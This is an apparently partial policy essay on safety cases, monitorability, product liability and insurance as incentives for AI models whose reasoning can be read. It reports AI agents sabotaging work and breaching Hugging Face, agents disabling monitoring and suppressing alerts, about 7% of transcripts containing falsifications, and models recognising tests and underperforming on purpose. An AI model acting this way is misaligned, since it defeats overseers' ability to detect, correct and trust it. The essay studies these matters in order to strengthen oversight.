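Leading developers have started to use the idea of safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for future models, including one that would rely on interpretability research. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for safety-case reviews before it releases models with certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as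 an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI had already imposed a burden of proof on itself. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. But OpenAI both set the standard of proof and judged whether it had met it, whereas an offshore operator has to persuade a regulator.

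### What losing monitorability adds to the cost

OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, yet its November measurements indicate that monitoring will get harder as models scale. OpenAI notes that overseers could watch a model's actions or internal signals, but it has so far also relied on the chain of thought. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, the company will need other evidence for its safety cases.

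A developer with a less reliable monitor must show that its agents attempt sabotage less often. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one undetected act of sabotage in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor misses 5% of attempts, the developer must show that agents attempt sabotage in no more than one task in 5,000. If the monitor misses 40%, the limit falls to one in 40,000.

| | Monitor reads the reasoning | Monitor sees only actions |
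|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts missed | 5% | 40% |
| Highest acceptable rate of attempts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Trials needed with no attempts | 15,000 | 120,000 |
| Days of testing, at 5,000 trials a day | 3 | 24 |

The third row uses the rule of thumb that if *n* trials produce no attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. At $50 a trial, the opaque model would cost an extra $5.25 million to test and would reach customers three weeks later. Both belong in the last term of the break-even condition, the saving in compliance cost or delay. A developer that could make its opaque model's monitor catch more sabotage by other means would avoid some of the extra testing cost.

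Monitoring has a running cost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's expanded monitoring at about 20%. A legible design saves money overall only if it cuts the cost of the rest of the safety case by more than it adds in monitoring and computing costs.

Safety cases also depend on somebody being able to reject them. If a company judges its own safety case, it can respond to weaker evidence by lowering its standards. Existing and proposed rules only partly address this. Constantin points out that under the EU's code of practice, monitorability reports at least have an outside reader, the European Commission's AI Office. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared industry safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before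 passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The first check would focus on monitorability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. This seems sensible, since models with lower perplexity tend to do more reasoning without writing it down. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass, so developers can't yet estimate how much a legible design would save them.

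### The case for approving opaque systems

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about how a model works internally is useful but should not be the deciding condition for approving the model for use.

Some people point out that societies have long relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate on the basis of her training, exams and supervised practice, without needing a theory of her brain. Afterwards, other institutions monitor her results, patients can sue, and a regulator can take away her licence. They therefore argue that a demand to see inside an AI system is a different kind of standard from the one society applies to people, rather than a stricter version of it.

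Their other main reason is that a model's abilities are uneven. They cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. Approving or banning a model as a whole would therefore be too broad, so regulators should approve particular uses.

Understanding a model may also fail to make it safer. In one clinical study, a model's internal signals identified hazards better than its answers did, by 53 percentage points. The model contained the right information but often didn't use it in its answers, and the researchers who found that information couldn't simply make the model use it.

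Konrad and colleagues propose "calibrated verification", which requires six protections. Approval would cover a defined use, and outsiders would be able to check the results. The system's user would monitor it after release, and a named party would be responsible for harm. People affected could challenge decisions, and the authority could withdraw its approval. A use that lacked any one of the six would fail, however well it did on the others. The researchers rate criminal risk scores like COMPAS as weak on four.

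The objection is persuasive against a law that would require developers to explain a model's internals completely. No developer of a large language model could comply, and even a full explanation of a badly supervised system would not give people a way to appeal its decisions.

But the proposal still leaves a reason to reward legibility. Someone has to monitor the system and check its results, and readable reasoning can make both jobs cheaper. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. Like a safety case, their six conditions could reward legible designs wherever legibility helps meet them.

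### What testing can miss

Calibrated verification relies heavily on observed behaviour, but a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also cite findings that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing.

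Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 100 but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only about one test in 500. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be five times too low. The 120,000 clean trials in the invented safety case would therefore be much weaker evidence than the statistics imply. Readable reasoning might reveal that the model had recognised the test, although models don't always write down what influenced them.

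A surgeon also knows when she is taking an exam, but colleagues watch her work for years, and her mistakes reach only her own patients. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same fault, before anyone withdraws approval. Monitoring after release is also often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found a prospective study of performance after release in the documents of only 62. They want regulators to fix this, but even medicine is still far from the system they describe.

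One proposed answer to unreliable tests is to use a wider range of evaluators, including technical specialists, experts in the field and people affected by the system, and to publish their disagreements. This should catch more problems, but it won't help much if all the evaluators see the same misleading behaviour.

### Producing evidence before verifying claims

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, argues that companies' safety claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove cleanly. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

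Calibrated verification and safety cases both need an accepted way to tell whether a claim is true, and no such method exists for loss of control. DO-178C works partly because engineers agree on what a requirement, a line of code and a passed test are.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about through public documents because they find it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job or had been too friendly to the company that gave it access. She accepts that companies will withhold some information to protect intellectual property.

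Legible models are valuable under this approach even before regulators agree on a standard. Without the agents' raw chains of thought, METR would have had much less evidence about their motives to publish from its Hugging Face investigation, which Cotra offers as an example.

Publishing evidence could, however, penalise developers of more legible models. Suppose investigators find 12 sabotage attempts by a model whose reasoning they can read, and three by an opaque one. The opaque model looks safer, but investigators may have missed most of what it did. Placing the burden of proof on developers corrects for this if the regulator counts missing evidence against them. The opaque model's developer would then have to show that the model made only three attempts, which could be difficult without readable reasoning.

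## Liability for harm done by opaque models

Safety regulators can place the burden of proof on developers before release. After an accident, the burden usually falls on the injured person, who must show that the product was defective or the developer was at fault, and that this caused the harm. Both are hard to show when nobody can tell how a model works, so a developer may pay less for accidents because its model is opaque. Lawmakers can reverse this advantage, and the European Union has partly done so.

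### How opacity protects a defendant

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. She can see that they are gone, but not why. The developer might suggest that another program deleted them, that her instructions were unclear, or that the agent made a sensible choice that turned out badly. An American or British court would normally require her to show that her explanation is more likely than not. If several explanations remain about equally plausible, she loses, even if the developer has proved none of them.

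O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, so AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They describe the incidents of 2026 in criminal-law terms, calling AI "guilty" and the attack on Hugging Face a conspiracy. A person's guilt often depends on intent, and a readable chain of thought is probably the best available evidence of what an agent was trying to do.

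Courts infer people's intentions from their words and actions. They could judge an AI agent by its actions too, or hold its developer liable regardless of fault. O'Keefe and Winter's argument is therefore strongest where liability depends on what went wrong inside the model or on what its developer should have noticed.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under recital 13, part of the Directive's preamble.

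An injured person must prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the manufacturer present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, if the cost and effort are reasonable. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

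Disclosure alone does little to help someone suing over an opaque model, because a list of billions of parameters is not an explanation they can use. The Directive therefore adds another presumption for claimants who, even after disclosure, face "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its causal link to the harm, particularly because of technical complexity. If such a claimant shows that either is likely, the court must presume it, and the manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

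### One claim against two models

Suppose Ana buys an AI agent in 2027 and asks it to sort the photographs on her home computer. By evening, twenty years of family pictures have disappeared, and she pays a specialist €3,000 to recover some of them. Her backup software shows that the pictures were there when the agent started work, and that evidence is enough for the court to order disclosure.

If the model is opaque, the developer hands over a list of the agent's actions, including the command that deleted the pictures, and one line of reasoning, "Tidying up duplicates". Ana's expert can't find out why the agent mistook the pictures for duplicates. He repeats the task 50 times on similar folders, and the agent deletes original pictures in three of the runs. Other customers have reported similar losses. The judge could decide that a defect is likely and that Ana can't reasonably prove more,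 and so apply the presumption. The judge could also presume a defect by finding that the deletion was an obvious malfunction.

The developer must now show that the agent worked properly, and this defense is harder to make because its own engineers can't read the model either. Under ordinary rules, that opacity would have protected the developer.

If the model is legible, its written reasoning might show that the agent saw matching file names, assumed the files were copies and deleted them without comparing the pictures. Ana can then prove both the defect and its effect without any presumption. But the reasoning might show that the agent relied on a note in which Ana had marked the folder as backed up and ready to delete. This would give the developer a defence that it would lack with an opaque model, because a list of actions would show only that the agent had opened the note, along with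 hundreds of other files.

If 100 such claims were brought and the model was at fault in 60, the court could read the legible model's reasoning and decide every claim correctly, so its developer would pay 60. Under ordinary rules, perhaps only 10 claimants could prove their case against the opaque model, so the legible model's developer would pay six times as many claims as its rival. With the presumption, perhaps 90 claimants would win against the opaque model, including 30 who shouldn't, and the legible model's developer would pay a third fewer claims than its rival.

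The Directive also gives other businesses a reason to prefer legible models. If a company builds its product around another developer's defective model, both can be liable to the injured person, and whichever one pays can seek a contribution from the other. If the company pays, it needs evidence that the model's defect caused the harm to recover money from the developer, and that evidence is easier to get from a model it can inspect.

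### Gaps in the European rules

Only people can claim for their own injuries under the Directive, although an insurer that has compensated them can take over the claim. Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim under it. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A person who suffers only financial loss or discrimination has no claim. The people whose data the Hugging Face agents reached would not necessarily have one either. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but access alone doesn't destroy or corrupt data.

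Under the Directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one is on the market. A court must still consider the product's design and technical features, so a legible rival could be useful evidence of how much safety people are entitled to expect.

One defence may even reward opacity. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The developer of an opaque model might argue that no existing method could have found the fault, which would be hard to argue about a legible model. But a developer can't rely on its own ignorance if others knew how to find the fault, and ordinary testing might have revealed it. A developer that keeps control of its model must also keep up with new knowledge after the sale. Member states can keep existing laws that remove the defence, or remove it for particular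 kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

Each country must put the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, claimants there may be unable to rely on the Directive, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts may also differ over what "likely" means. An Irish claimant already needs to show only that her case is more likely than not, so a presumption that first requires her to show likelihood may add little. German judges normally have to be convinced that a claim is true, so the same presumption could help a German claimant much more.

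In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which might have covered companies such as Hugging Face. For claims that depend on a defendant's fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend mostly on each country's ordinary law.

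### A legible model as the safer design

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts. The American Law Institute set out a widely used rule in 1998. Under this rule, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and not using that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. The alternative need not have been on sale, but it must have been feasible when the defendant sold the product. Some states instead consider whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect.

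Courts may treat chatbots as services, so it's uncertain whether these rules apply to them. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, could help clarify such product liability theories. Florida sued OpenAI on ten counts in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the two product liability counts as the most consequential.

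If the rules do apply, a claimant could propose a legible architecture as the alternative design. A court would then weigh the alternative's added cost and lost usefulness against the harm it prevents. Suppose a developer's agents attempt 100 harmful acts a year, each of which would cause $2 million of damage. All of them occur in risky agent work, which makes up a tenth of the model's use. As in the earlier safety case, a monitor misses 40% of attempts if it sees only actions and 5% if it can read the reasoning. The opaque model therefore causes $80 million of harm a year and the legible one $10 million.

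| Alternative design | Added cost in first year, $ million | Harm avoided, $ million | Does the benefit exceed the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model for all work | 49,500 | 80 at most | No |
| Smaller model with longer reasoning for all work | 200 | 70 | No |
| Smaller model with longer reasoning for risky work only | 20 | 70 | Yes |

The added costs are for the same hypothetical developer as before. A claimant would do best to propose the narrowest alternative, because it avoids as much harm as using the smaller model everywhere, at a tenth of the cost. But the smaller model may do the risky work less well, and if customers value the lost performance at more than $50 million a year, even the narrow alternative fails.

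The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced her injury, and legible reasoning can do that only if someone reads it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the monitoring that wasn't running during the Hugging Face attack would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This is strong evidence that readable reasoning is valuable, but weaker evidence that OpenAI chose the wrong architecture, because the company could have prevented the attack by monitoring the model it already had.

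The 1998 rule also puts the burden of proof on the claimant, who has to show that the alternative was reasonable. This could require expensive experts and access to the developer's internal tests. In California, under a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that can't measure what its model might do would struggle to prove this.

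A legible architecture could qualify as a reasonable alternative design, most plausibly for limited uses and where a similar product already exists. The best example might be a developer's own earlier model, if it was easier to monitor and could do the same job. The argument would be much weaker against a new model with extra abilities that customers badly need.

### California's case against OpenAI

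The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November 2026 relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, without raising the question of design defects. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

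The state can make these allegations without explaining how the agents reasoned. It is suing over what OpenAI decided, promised and failed to monitor, so an opaque model would offer the company little protection. Four advocacy groups had filed a similar suit under the same unfair competition law a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

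The penalties in California's case might be small. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to customers. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes. An order to monitor agents effectively could encourage legible design more than the fines would, because OpenAI would then need models that its monitors could follow.

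The state is also using OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general cited both the company's November research on models becoming harder to supervise and its disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

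Other developers could conclude that it's safer not to investigate or publish. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to the complaint, the company disclosed only 27 of the incidents publicly and gave investigators little more than published material and redacted messages. A company that never looked for such incidents would have had fewer to disclose, but it would have been easier to accuse of inadequate monitoring.

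### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon make such cases easier to bring. The CLAIM Act, a draft House bill of 7 October from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party like Hugging Face has no contract with the developer, so it can't rely on contract law. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

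A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft could strengthen liability nationally while removing stricter state rules. Democrats won both chambers in November. The bills they are preparing cover company liability, among other subjects (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

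The incentive to design legible models depends more on who loses the case when nobody can explain an accident than on how many people can sue. If a law lets more people sue but still requires them to prove how a model failed, most of the new successful claims will be against developers of legible models.

### The incentive not to know

A legible model's records can give claimants the evidence they need to win. They can also show that employees saw warnings and ignored them, which could lead an American court to add punitive damages. A developer that cares only about money will therefore compare how often each design causes harm and how often victims can prove it:

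*expected damages = harm caused × chance that victims win compensation*

In the invented example, the opaque model causes $80 million of harm a year and the legible one $10 million. If victims recover 10% of their losses in court when the model is opaque and 90% when it is legible, the developer pays $8 million for the opaque model and $9 million for the legible one, even though the opaque model does eight times as much harm.

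Lawmakers could respond in several ways. The percentages below are also invented.

| Rule | Opaque model pays, $ million | Legible model pays, $ million | Saving from legible design, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove how the model failed | 8 (10% of harm) | 9 (90%) | −1 |
| Courts draw an adverse inference from opacity | 56 (70%) | 9 (90%) | 47 |
| Strict liability | 76 (95%) | 9.5 (95%) | 66.5 |
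| Safe harbour that halves damages for legible models | 8 (10%) | 4.5 (45%) | 3.5 |

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party because evidence is missing. The Directive's presumptions work similarly. American law is narrower, because federal judges can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were damaging to a party only if that party should have kept them and lost them on purpose. If a model's reasoning was never recorded, no record was lost, so lawmakers would have to extend the inference to developers who chose an architecture that produced no useful record.

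Record-keeping duties could support such an inference by specifying what developers must save. If European lawmakers made readable records a mandatory safety requirement for certain uses, a developer's failure to comply could also lead courts to presume a defect under the Directive. But a duty to save the chain of thought achieves less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Agents may also tamper with the records, so developers would need to store them where agents can't alter them. Henry notes METR's finding that about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsifications.

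Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply it to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Victims would no longer need to explain the model, though they would still have to prove whose agent harmed them. Strict liability gives the largest saving in the table because the developer pays for nearly all the harm under either design. But the developer must also pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented, which could discourage useful services.

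A safe harbour, which protects companies that meet certain conditions, would reduce damages for developers that keep readable records and monitor them. American federal courts already offer a similar but smaller protection. They generally don't let claimants use repairs made after an accident as proof that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. However, a broad safe harbour would leave people harmed by legible models with less compensation, and in the example it saves the developer $3.5 million, far less than the $20 million cost of the narrow legible design. A narrower safe harbour could prevent claimants from using a company's published safety research against it while still letting them use its records of the accident.

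Of these options, an adverse inference seems to encourage legibility best, because it rewards developers for keeping the record as well as for preventing accidents with it. In the example, that reward would more than cover the cost of the narrow legible design. But the rule needs a clear test of which records are good enough, or developers could satisfy it with long transcripts that reveal little.

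### Harms too large to pay for

All these rules depend on the developer being able to pay. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If a legible design cost $200 million a year and halved the risk, it would avoid $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to build the opaque model even under strict liability and with perfect courts.

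The Directive lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, when a liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme could help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if riskier companies paid more into it. Compulsory insurance could work similarly if insurers were willing to sell enough cover.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk they took while they can still afford to. American courts would probably need new legislation to do this, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed single-digit multiples of the compensation, which may be small for a near miss. A court would also need to know how close the accident came to disaster. An agent's written reasoning might show whether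 it had planned to go further, so a developer could again benefit from a model that left no such evidence, unless the court drew an adverse inference from its absence.

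## Insurance and the pricing of opaque AI

A developer that faces liability can pay for accidents as they happen, or pay an insurer every year to cover part of the cost. Because the premium is due before any accident, an insurer that charged less for models it could inspect would reward legible design immediately. Insurers once did something similar for steam boilers, but many are still deciding whether to cover AI at all.

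### How an insurer builds a premium

*premium = expected claims + loading for uncertainty + expenses*

Expected claims are the average amount the insurer thinks it will pay out in a year. The loading covers the risk that this estimate is wrong or that the year is unusually bad. An insurer has to hold capital for such years, and its investors want a return on it. If it sets aside $60 million for one policy and investors want 10% a year, the loading is $6 million. Expenses include staff, commissions and any inspection.

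A legible model could reduce the first two parts. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can prevent some accidents, and an insurer that understands the model may trust its own estimate more and hold less capital. Expenses could rise, because somebody has to do the reading. Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover:

| Invented amounts, $ million a year | Opaque model | Legible model |
|---|---|---|
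| Expected claims | 6 | 4 |
| Loading for uncertainty | 6 | 2 |
| Expenses | 3 | 4 |
| **Premium** | **15** | **10** |

Most of the saving comes from the loading. There is some evidence that good records can limit the worst losses, which determine how much capital an insurer needs. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu (2026) tested controls based on an agent's trace, a record of the steps it took. On 1,000 real traces, the controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But the traces recorded actions, so the result doesn't show how much readable reasoning would add.

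Legibility could also help with two problems in insurance. Customers may become careless once they have cover (moral hazard), and the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy it (adverse selection). Both are worse when the customer knows much more than the insurer. An insurer with access to a developer's logs could at least check that the developer was running the monitoring it had promised.

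However, an insurer pays damages, so a legible model could cost more to insure if opacity protects defendants in court, as in the earlier liability example. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues more broadly that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### The discount that would repay a legible design

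*discount needed = extra yearly cost of the legible design ÷ premium for the opaque model*

The hypothetical developer's narrow legible design, a smaller model that reasons for longer on risky work only, costs an extra $20 million a year. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks by October 2025, and that specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. In the table, every policy is assumed to cost 5% of the amount covered.

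| Cover | Premium, $ million | Discount needed to repay $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (largest specialist policy) | 2.5 | 800% |
| $300 million (OpenAI's reported cover) | 15 | 133% |
| $2 billion (invented) | 100 | 20% |

At the first two levels, the developer would need a discount of more than 100%, so even free insurance wouldn't repay the cost of the design. If the $300 million policy cost 10% of the cover instead of 5%, the developer would still need a two-thirds discount. A discount on today's policies could only supplement other rewards, like the $5 million in the first break-even example.

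Insurance might influence developers more through their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to a year's fees, and that other developers offer comparable terms, so customers carry much of the remaining risk. If 20,000 businesses each paid $10,000 a year for AI insurance and got 10% off for using a legible model, they would save $20 million a year. The developer could capture part of that saving by charging more for the model.

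### Boilers that insurers inspected

In the 1850s, steam boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re, which owns the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. Many people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. An association founded in Manchester in 1855 began inspecting boilers but did not insure them, and four years later another English company did both. Hartford brought the idea to the United States in 1866.

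Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around 1916, explains how the price worked. Hartford first charged 1% to 1.5% of the amount insured, depending on the boiler's pressure. A plant with $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at 80 pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. Fitch later recommended this formula:

*premium = 2M + N(0.10M + 25) + L*

*M* is the cover in thousands of dollars, *N* is the number of boilers and *L* is an adjustment for the inspector's travel. With $50,000 of cover, two boilers and no adjustment, the premium is $160, of which $110 pays for losses and $50 for inspection and overheads. Across the business, inspection took about half of all premiums. Fitch also noted that risks and inspection costs varied by type of boiler, so insurers had reason to consider a boiler's design.

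In 1915 the inspectors recorded 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. Fitch wrote that inspection had steadily reduced losses relative to premiums, and that insurers who cut spending on it risked a much larger rise in claims.

The evidence on explosions is weaker. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported in 1869 that in one month only one of the 2,500 boilers under Hartford's care had suffered even slight damage. But Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites Hartford's records of 170 American explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. That is nearly twice the rate of the 1850s, though there were probably many more boilers by then. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance, which would make inspection look more effective than it was.

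Locomotive boilers are a useful comparison because railways mostly didn't insure them. They had a very bad accident record until federal regulators took control of their design, construction and inspection, after which Fitch saw a noticeable fall in explosions. Inspection therefore seems to have helped regardless of who required it, and for locomotives the government had to require it.

A boiler inspector also knew to look for corrosion and cracked plates. These defects had a known link to explosions, and the owner could repair them. An AI inspector has no comparable list of dangerous defects.

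### Why cyber insurers settled for questionnaires

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The department hoped insurers would spread good security practices, as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that this effort largely failed. Many victims kept attacks quiet, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

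Most cyber insurers sent customers questionnaires instead of testing their networks, because testing needed expertise and money and insurers were competing for customers in a growing market. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some old accounts didn't have it. Insurers set most prices by revenue and industry. If AI insurers do the same, two developers of equal size will pay the same premium even if one of them has a model that nobody can interpret.

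Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He works for an AI insurer but did the research before joining it. He points out that cyber insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously and now agree on some compulsory controls, including multi-factor authentication. According to Tech Policy Press, insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even crude pricing can discourage risk because companies pay more as they expand their activity.

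That last argument is reasonable for AI safety in general, but a premium based on size gives a developer no reason to choose a legible design. It rewards the developer for selling less, whichever model it sells.

Cyber insurance also shows that an insurer can prefer that less be known about an incident. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might likewise advise a developer to keep fewer readable records. Trout proposes that governments require disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

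### Exclusions since January 2026

Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an industry estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies. Insurers are now trying to reduce this exposure.

Verisk, whose ISO business writes standard wording for American insurers, released three exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work.

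CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 exclusion records in force by August. Some insurers may never use theirs. AIG sought approval but said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

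Opacity is one reason insurers give for their reluctance to cover AI. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic, who called AI outputs "too much of a black box". Mosaic covers some software with AI features but has declined to cover large language models. CSIS adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. A legible model would help insurers check the controls more than it would help them learn which models customers use or why.

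The exclusions don't distinguish between legible and opaque models. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A language model built around named concepts fits that definition as well as any other model does. A developer that made its model easier to inspect would therefore lose the same cover as its rivals.

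### What specialist policies examine

Some insurers sell separate AI policies. Munich Re has offered one since 2018 that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers failures such as false statements by AI, up to $25 million per customer. It is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, which means that a Lloyd's insurer supplies the capital and lets it issue policies within set limits. AgentInsured notes that a firm in this position can both test an AI system and decide whether to insure it, while the Lloyd's insurer keeps the right to audit those decisions.

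The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents for up to $50 million and requires them to meet its own standard, AIUC-1. The certification firm LRQA says the AIUC-1 audit examines a company's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and includes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained cover in February 2026 after a certification involving more than 5,000 simulations, according to AiNews. AIUC intends to offer better terms for safer systems, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags (Fortune, 2025). In November, Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) announced another policy, for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf.

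*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies, extensions and exclusions, using mainly public material. It found that insurers were specialising by type of failure, such as declining accuracy, false statements or deepfake fraud.

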